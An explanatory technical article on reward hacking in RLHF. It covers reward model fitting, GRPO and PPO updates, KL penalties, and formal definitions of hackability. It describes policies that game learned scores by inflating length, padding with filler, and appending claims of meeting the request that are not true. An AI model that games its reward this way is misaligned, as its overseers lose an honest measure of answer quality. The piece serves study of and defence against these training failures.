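# Reward hacking of learned preference models: length inflation, other exploits of the score, and what delays them

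## Training a language model against a learned preference score

Reward hacking happens when a language model in training gets a higher score without giving better answers. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out behavior, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward whatever scored higher. The problem is acute when the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between answers to score a response to a prompt. Developers rely on reward models for creative writing, conversation and counseling, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong. The most visible result of reward hacking is that the language model's answers get longer, since many reward models give longer answers higher scores.

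The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this last step, researchers call the language model the policy and each response it samples a rollout.

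### From choices to a score

A labeler sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. On some interfaces, the labeler also rates how much better it is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard this rating and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Because the choice is relative, the record looks the same whether both responses are wrong or both are excellent. The labeler is often another language model, which costs less than a human, and outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgments went into the latest commercial models. Language models phrase things differently, so developers prefer to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train or a closely related one.

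To turn these choices into a score, most developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that each observed choice is a noisy reflection of the two strengths. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and the logistic function σ converts a difference between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

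The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small layer added on top, which reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs r. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimizing the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Developers typically go through the data only once, to keep the network from memorizing it.

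Only the difference between two scores enters this formula, and that has a consequence for everything built on it. Take any quantity c that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. The difference becomes

(r(chosen) + c) − (r(rejected) + c) = r(chosen) − r(rejected),

so the probability and the loss stay exactly as they were. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition and adds that the loss carries no direct information about whether a response is good in absolute terms. The score therefore has no natural zero. A response with a score of 3 to one prompt may be worse than a response with a score of −1 to another, and no threshold marks the point at which an answer becomes good enough.

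*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and that the Bradley-Terry model is one of several ways to do this. But the fitting procedure no longer guarantees the right order once the policy begins to produce text unlike anything the labelers compared.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now a common algorithm for the last stage. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter of condolence and the policy samples a group of four letters. The reward model scores each one. GRPO then computes each letter's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score, here 2.5, from the letter's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, here 1.5.

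| Letter | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.00 |
| B | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| D | 5.0 | +2.5 | +1.67 |

The algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that letter D becomes more probable and the other three less so, each in proportion to its advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of this change by dropping a piece of text from the update once its probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Real groups are larger than four. The training run in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, sampled 64 responses to every question.

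Subtracting the mean removes any constant shared by all the scores for a prompt, so GRPO suits a score with no meaningful zero. Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the last column. Four terrible letters would also get the same advantages as four good ones if the gaps between their scores were the same. GRPO reinforces some of the responses unless all the scores are equal.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in the reward model. If the gaps shrink a hundredfold, to scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, the advantages are again identical, even though differences that small may be only noise. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division for a similar reason, because the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely vary.

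Every word of letter D also receives the same advantage. If D was kinder than the others and twice as long, the update reinforces both kindness and length. Only comparisons across many other groups can separate the two, and even those can't if the reward model itself credits length.

The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the remaining reward at each point in a response, and uses that prediction in place of the group's mean. PPO can therefore give different words different advantages, but it requires keeping another large network in memory.

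### Keeping the policy near its start

Developers usually do not let the policy chase the score freely. They measure how far it has moved from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model, and charge it for the distance. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. Then

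KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over responses y sampled from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability. If each response the policy samples is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence adds up over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

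The KL divergence from the reference model is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's current responses. If the policy stops writing responses that made up half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is only 0.69 nats. If it always writes one response to which the reference model gave a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is almost 14 nats.

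Training with the penalty means maximizing

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it into the loss as a separate term; the run in *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Lambert reports that most RLHF training still used a KL penalty in 2026.

The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

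π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about seven times as often when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Errors in the score are exponentiated too, so a reward model that overrates a bad response by one point makes that response more common by the same factor.

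### What counts as reward hacking

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what people want and that the policy is trained to raise. To find out whether the answers improve, experimenters need a second measurement that is not used in training. This measurement, called the gold reward, is usually the score of a larger model or an outside benchmark. It is also a stand-in for quality, but the policy has had no opportunity to exploit it.

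Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its proxy reward while the true quality of its output stays the same or falls. For example, *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in creative writing, models trained by RLHF often append long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the user's request, even when it does not.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

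J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one measure and lowers the other. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives one point for cleaning the attic alone and none for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe in this example, because whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the owner values the higher-ranked set at least as much.

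Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy does each thing, and a stochastic policy can adjust those frequencies in any direction by small amounts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Language models choose their words with some probability, so this result applies to them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form the second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies. In that setting, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, so long as the policies' patterns of behavior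 do not all lie on one line.

The theorem proves that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their strict definition weakens the practical conclusion, and they leave open whether a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization. For a developer with a flawed reward model, the question is how long training can run before the flaws dominate the results.

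Later work defines reward hacking by what happens during training. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), it occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for a benchmark score that declines while the reward model's score keeps rising. Suppose the gold reward climbs from 50 to 60 and then sinks to 55 as the reward model's score keeps rising. The first test doesn't count this as reward hacking, because the run finishes above its start, but the second does. The second test is more useful for deciding when to stop training because it detects the late decline.

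That last stretch, in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, is called overoptimization. It differs from overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. An overoptimized policy, as Lambert explains, really has become better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer means better answers.

### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

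Developers don't need a reward model for some tasks. If the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's solution against test cases. Tasks like these are called verifiable. Writing a short story or replying to someone in distress is non-verifiable, because no program or answer key can mark the response right or wrong.

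Jia and colleagues describe a range of tasks, with mathematics and code at one end, questions from many school and university subjects with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and extended conversation at the other end. A single request can also combine elements from both ends. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the letters, but no existing program can judge whether the poem is good.

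Verifiable rewards are now standard for mathematics and code, largely because they withstand much longer training than learned scores do. They are still imperfect proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns full reward. But further optimization doesn't make the check on the answer itself less reliable, provided the checking program is sound.

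For open-ended tasks, the main alternative to the preference score is the rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model applies to each response. Lambert reproduces one for a request to plan a museum exhibit of mysterious artifacts. Some of its items are nearly checkable, such as naming exactly five artifacts, while others require "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared and calibrated rubric. A preference model needs no list, because it can learn qualities that people recognize in an answer but would struggle to spell out. On that reasoning, they trained a counseling model in 2026 against a Bradley-Terry score derived from clinical psychologists' judgments. Without a list, however, nobody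 knows in advance which features of the preferred answers the preference model has learned to reward.

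## How a preference for long answers takes over training

Reward models end up rewarding length more often than any other feature. In their survey, Wang and colleagues rank this kind of stylistic exploit as the most common form of reward hacking in language models. The policy raises its score by adding repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. The process starts with a modest preference for longer answers in the training data. Fitting the reward model tends to strengthen that preference, and the reinforcement learning update can then give length far more weight than the labelers did.

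### Longer answers win more often

Complex answers are hard to judge, and people tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the resulting imbalance toward longer answers in three public collections of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from the StackExchange websites, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains conversations and uses no human judgments. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the one it wrote under an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, counts as the worse reply.

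The longer answer is labeled as the better one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. RLCD has the largest imbalance even though it uses no human raters, so human taste can't be the only source of the preference for length.

The Bradley-Terry loss turns such an imbalance into points. As an illustration, take a dataset in which the longer answer wins 65% of the pairs and nothing else separates winners from losers. If the reward model gives the longer answer a bonus of w points, its average loss is

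loss(w) = −0.65 · log σ(w) − 0.35 · log σ(−w).

This is smallest when σ(w) = 0.65, which gives

w = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62.

If the longer answer in a typical pair is 1.5 times as long as the other, and the fitted score rises linearly with the logarithm of length, the slope is 0.62 / ln(1.5) ≈ 1.53 points per unit of log length. Multiplying this slope by the difference in log length gives the predicted score difference for any pair of answers.

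| Length relative to the other answer | Lead in score | Predicted chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.62 | 65% |
| 2 times | 1.06 | 74% |
| 4 times | 2.12 | 89% |
| 8 times | 3.17 | 96% |

Only the top row is based on choices labelers made. The labelers in this example never saw one answer eight times as long as another, and they might have hated the longer one. The reward model still predicts that they would choose it 96% of the time, and no pair in the training data contradicts that prediction.

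The logarithm is a fairly cautious assumption. If the score rose in proportion to length rather than its logarithm, and the answers in a typical pair had 200 and 300 tokens, an answer of 1,600 tokens would score 8.7 points higher than one of 200 tokens. A real network need not follow either curve, but it has to assign some score to answers longer than any in its training data.

### Reward models lean on length more than the data do

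A reward model can learn a strong length preference from a dataset with only a weak imbalance, contrary to what the arithmetic above suggests. Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to each dataset, sampled eight answers per prompt, and computed the correlation between an answer's length and its score. The average correlation was highest on WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest imbalance, at 0.72. It was 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack.

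To find out why, they tracked each training pair over five passes through the data, recording the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. This difference measures how confidently the network reproduces the label. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, meaning the network never learned to tell the two answers apart. In most of the pairs the network predicted confidently, the longer answer was the chosen one. When the network was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

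The reward model seems to learn length because it learns little else. On WebGPT it agreed with only 61.5% of held-out labels, where guessing would give 50%. If most judgments are too subtle for the model to reproduce, a small number of easy pairs can shape the score, and in these datasets the easy pairs are those where length predicts the label. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one improved accuracy only slightly.

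Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, treat the same problem as confounding. In their causal diagram, the features of a prompt and response that people care about determine the true preference, and length is a nuisance feature that correlates with those features. The correlation may come from a common cause, or from annotators who lean toward longer text. For example, writers who know a subject well may include more relevant facts and therefore write more. Preference pairs built from their answers cannot show whether the facts or the extra words won the comparison. A network that predicts the choices can use either one, and length is much easier to detect.

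Developers usually test a reward model on pairs that they held back from training. Those pairs come from the same writers and annotators as the training pairs, so length predicts the winner there too, and a reward model that relies on length can get a nearly perfect score. Length stops predicting the better response only when reinforcement learning begins, because a policy can add words without adding facts.

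Shen and colleagues found weaker correlations between score and length, of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18, in three reward models they trained on human judgments from the AI company Anthropic. These may be weaker partly because they computed each correlation over a whole evaluation set rather than among answers to one prompt. Scores for different prompts can differ by an arbitrary constant, which obscures any relation with length.

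Singhal and colleagues' data covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness. When they trained a reward model on the harmlessness judgments alone, longer answers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and score. Refusals are short and usually harmless. A reward model therefore learns its length preference from its data, and that preference can favor either longer or shorter answers.

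### The update gives small differences full weight

A weak length preference in the reward model can still dominate training, because GRPO divides the gaps between scores by the group's standard deviation, which cancels their overall size. Suppose the policy answers a prompt four times, and the answers are equally good but differ in length. The table compares a reward model that gives a tiny bonus for length with one that gives a bonus a hundred times as large.

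| Answer | Tokens | Reward, slight length preference | Reward, strong length preference | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.00 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 200 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.45 |
| C | 300 | 0.02 | 2 | +0.45 |
| D | 400 | 0.03 | 3 | +1.34 |

The policy moves toward answer D equally fast in both cases.

Length would matter much less if the four answers differed in quality. If those differences gave the scores a standard deviation of about 1, the 0.03 points that separate the shortest answer from the longest would change the gap between their advantages by only 0.03. When quality is tied, the same 0.03 points create a gap of 2.7. Length therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good, and such prompts are likely to become more common as the policy's answers become more consistent.

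Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO would still rank the answers in each group the same way and favor D, but the update from the group with the slight preference would be a hundred times weaker than the update from the group with the strong one. Random errors in the scores push the policy in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel over many prompts, but a length preference pushes it toward longer answers every time.

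Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this amplification directly, though with a different reward. He trained language models to act as agents in a text game about household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing the task and nothing for failing, plus a small bonus for correctly predicting what it would observe next. The bonus had a coefficient λ, which a developer would expect to control its influence. But when every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them. If the bonus supplies nearly all of the remaining spread, the advantage of attempt i is

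(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

where sᵢ is the attempt's bonus before scaling, s̄ is the group's mean and σₛ its standard deviation. The coefficient cancels.

Wang then ran the training with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the agents became very good at predicting observations but ended with task success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of an agent trained without the bonus. These numbers don't carry over to a preference score, because the agents had a checkable task and the training code normalized over single steps rather than whole attempts. The same algebra still applies to any small term that is the main difference left between the responses in a group.

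Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Pref-GRPO*, a paper on image generation, that learned preference models often gave nearly identical scores to images generated from the same prompt. They showed that the size of the GRPO update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of those scores, and they attributed the reward hacking in their runs to this. As training continued, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated with one preference model and unnaturally dark with another.

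Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This makes the update less sensitive to tiny gaps in the scores but wouldn't remove a consistent bias. If the comparing model always picked the longer of two texts, answers A to D in the table would win none, one third, two thirds and all of their comparisons, and their advantages would again run from −1.34 to +1.34.

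### Averaging over tokens

Many implementations contain a further length effect that has nothing to do with the reward model. GRPO, as first published, averages the loss over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Each token in a response therefore carries a weight of

advantage / number of tokens in the response.

With an advantage of +1, a token in a 100-token answer has a weight of 0.01, and a token in a 400-token answer has a weight of 0.0025. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the effect depends on the sign of the advantage. The update reinforces short above-average answers more strongly than long ones, which encourages brevity, but it penalizes long below-average answers less per token than short ones, so bad answers tend to grow.

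The test used mathematics problems and a program that awarded 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, kept length under control and made incorrect answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmarks. *RL in Name Only* (2025) supports the explanation with a simpler training method, under which a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone.

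*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this bias has little influence in GRPO because above-average and below-average responses roughly balance in each step. It considers the problem more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole response rather than of each token.

When a learned score is higher for longer answers, the below-average answers are mostly the short ones. In the group above, averaging gives each token of answer A a weight of −0.0134 and each token of answer D a weight of +0.0034. The strongest push per token therefore falls on the shortest answer, and it makes that answer's tokens less likely, including the token that ended it. This follows from the formula, but Liu and colleagues tested only a checkable reward, where the below-average answers were the wrong ones.

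DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, gives every token in the batch the same weight, regardless of the length of its response (*λ-GRPO*, 2025). If length still grows sharply under DAPO, averaging within each response can't be the cause.

### How far length could go

The KL penalty limits the growth, and the formula for the ideal policy shows how weak that limit can be. In the illustrative dataset, the score was 1.53 times the logarithm of length. The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), which in this case equals

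length^(1.53/β).

If two responses were equally likely before training and one is twice as long, the ideal policy produces the longer one about 8 times as often when β is 0.5, and almost 40,000 times as often when β is 0.1.

Very long responses are usually rare at first, which limits the average length. If the lengths originally followed an exponential distribution, in which each additional stretch of text is equally likely to be the last, the average would grow by a factor of 1 + 1.53/β, or about 4 for β = 0.5 and 16 for β = 0.1. In practice, training usually ends well before the policy reaches this optimum, or responses reach the maximum length set by the developers.

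### How much of the gain is length

In the founding study of length in RLHF, Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, does not normalize within groups. They started from 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models already trained to follow instructions, trained one policy on each of the three collections, and compared its answers with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
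|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To measure how much of the reward gain remains at equal length, "A Long Way to Go" sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. Any improvement within a bin must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, scores within bins barely improved, so 98% of the reward gain came from longer answers.

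That figure is uncertain because the trained WebGPT policy wrote so much more than the starting model that few length bins held answers from both. A second run with a KL penalty three times as strong produced more overlap, and 15.1% of the gain remained. On Stack, the starting model already wrote answers close to the maximum length, so there was less to gain from writing more. The method also attributes a gain to length when a longer answer scores higher because it contains a useful extra fact.

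The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that never looks at the words:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of judgments thus bought almost no measurable improvement over a target word count.

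The judges in these comparisons were language models, prompted through AlpacaFarm to simulate human annotators choosing between two answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favor length. To address this concern in part, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, without training it further, and submitted the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, whereas the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern, but on Stack the longest answers did nearly as well as the trained policies.

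Training for length therefore improved something besides length. The researchers suspect the KL penalty is the reason. Repetitive padding is very unlikely under the reference model, so it adds a lot of divergence, while more descriptive writing can reach the target length with less. Results on two of the collections fit this explanation. Without the penalty, the win rate for the length-only reward fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD, even though the answers got longer.

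### What happened when they tried to stop it

Singhal and colleagues next tried to keep answers from growing longer, starting with changes to the PPO stage. They tripled the KL coefficient, rescaled the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced overlong answers with other answers from the batch. On WebGPT, the changes that worked reduced the final length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The judges preferred these shorter answers to those from standard PPO in 45% to 49% of comparisons, slightly below an even split.

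But in every run that trained successfully, the answers still ended up longer than at the start, and the reward model scored them lower than the answers from standard PPO. Penalizing length worked only on RLCD, and removing long answers worked only on WebGPT. When each method was used on the other datasets, the policy could no longer raise its reward. This would be expected if the reward model mainly rewarded length.

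One method of reducing the reward model's length bias discards training pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as it loses. On WebGPT this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would get 50%. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can evidently learn to prefer longer answers from data that doesn't favor them on average.

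Another method adds artificial pairs in which an answer to the prompt is labeled better than an answer to an unrelated prompt. It lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the policies trained on these rewards still wrote longer answers than the starting models.

Stack was the exception. Balancing the data lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09 and its accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, still clearly better than chance. The policy trained on this reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before that training, and won 57% of comparisons against the standard PPO policy. The less accurate reward model presumably produced a better policy because its remaining accuracy came from something other than length.

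Another experiment suggests that the training algorithm alone did not lengthen the answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against the harmlessness reward model, its answers did not get longer. An algorithm that lengthened answers regardless of the reward should have done so there too. The algorithm was a possible cause because Liu and colleagues later inspected five open-source training libraries, including the one used in the 2023 experiments, and found that the PPO code in all five divides the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

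Length also grew under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Dropping the reward model doesn't help much if the pairs still favor longer answers.

### A run that reached the maximum length

The 2023 policies at most roughly doubled the length of their answers. A much more extreme case comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company NatureSelect on training a 32-billion-parameter model for emotional companionship. In one experiment, the reward was the raw score of WorldPM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that the team had fine-tuned on its own preference pairs.

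Response length rose to the maximum within a few training steps under both GRPO and DAPO, so the increase did not depend on averaging the loss within each response. The reward model reportedly strongly preferred longer responses regardless of their content.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words and so varies its responses more. In this run, entropy, reward and length all began to rise together, and the reward was approaching its maximum when entropy peaked and started to fall. They conclude that the policy was heading for the exploit from the beginning. In their account, some responses came out longer and scored higher while the policy was still varying its output, and it then narrowed its output to responses of that kind. The curves fit this account but don't prove that the rise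 in entropy caused the growth in length.

They attribute the reward model's preference to its training data. To build the pairs, they had another language model write replies of graded quality and rewrite the weaker ones into exemplary versions. The best replies became the chosen answers and lower-scoring ones became the rejected answers. The chosen answers were typically longer, which could happen without anyone preferring length, because revising a reply to improve it often lengthens it.

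The problem did not show up in ordinary testing. The fine-tuned WorldPM picked the chosen answer in 98% of held-out pairs, compared with 93% for a generative judge (a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding) that the team had trained for the same task. WorldPM's high accuracy is what Shen and colleagues would predict for a reward model that has found a shortcut. Training against the judge, by contrast, produced no sudden jump in reward or length. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, since the judge also graded each response against a reference answer and was used with a second reward for sounding human. It does show that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimization.

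### Longer answers are often better

Some of the growth in length is legitimate. The Echo-N1 team checked their preference pairs by hand and confirmed that the longer responses were often better. They objected only to how heavily the reward model weighted length. A reply to someone in distress may need several sentences to show an understanding of the problem, so a reward model that ignored length entirely would lose a real clue to quality.

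*A Long Way to Go* gives an example from WebGPT in which PPO both corrected an answer and padded it. The question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but it then continued for about 150 words, explaining why each of the other options was wrong and falsely attributing the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals.

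Growth in length is therefore not enough to establish reward hacking, which requires that true quality stays the same or falls. The WebGPT run is ambiguous by that standard, because nearly all of its reward gain came from length, but the judges still preferred its answers to the starting model's in 58% of comparisons. If the judges were right, the policy had improved, though for a reason that a word count could have captured.

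The balanced Stack run is better evidence that much of the usual growth is unnecessary, since its policy wrote about 40% less than the standard one and the judges preferred its answers. Extra length is plainly a fault in summarization, because a summary is supposed to be short. Shen and colleagues trained two policies to summarize Reddit posts, one with a KL penalty and one without. The policy with the penalty wrote summaries of 51 tokens on average, and the one without wrote 220. GPT-4 preferred the short summaries 58% to 42%, though removing the penalty may have damaged the long ones in other ways too.

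## How true quality rises and then falls as the score is optimized

As a policy is optimized against a reward model, people tend to find that its answers get better and then worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed this early on for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalties, so that some moved much further from their starting point than others, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference.

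Tracing this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, because neighboring policies differ only slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges.

### A large reward model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers that the policy had written to a broad range of instructions, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. The team trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores as optimization progressed.

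The gold model is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a later test of combining several reward models, explains that this difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture.

Because reward scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues shifted every score so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also scaled the gold score to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

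They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This procedure also has a KL divergence from the original policy, and a short calculation gives it exactly. Let u be the fraction of the original policy's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore

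KL = average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ten samples cost 1.4 nats and a thousand cost 5.9.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows a simple curve when they plot it against d = √KL:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The team chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then extended the experiment to 60,000. The formula still fit, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training.

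The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

dR/dd = α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β and R = α²/4β.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 148 samples to reach.

| Samples | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
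| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, and the top of the curve is fairly flat. Choosing among 60,000 answers is about as good as choosing among four. The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

For reinforcement learning,

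dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = βd.

The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a value of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its value to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality starts to fall, but it increases the peak quality by a smaller proportion.

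The two formulas shouldn't be compared at equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence for the same improvement, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, while best-of-n sampling searches close to the original policy. The two methods look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

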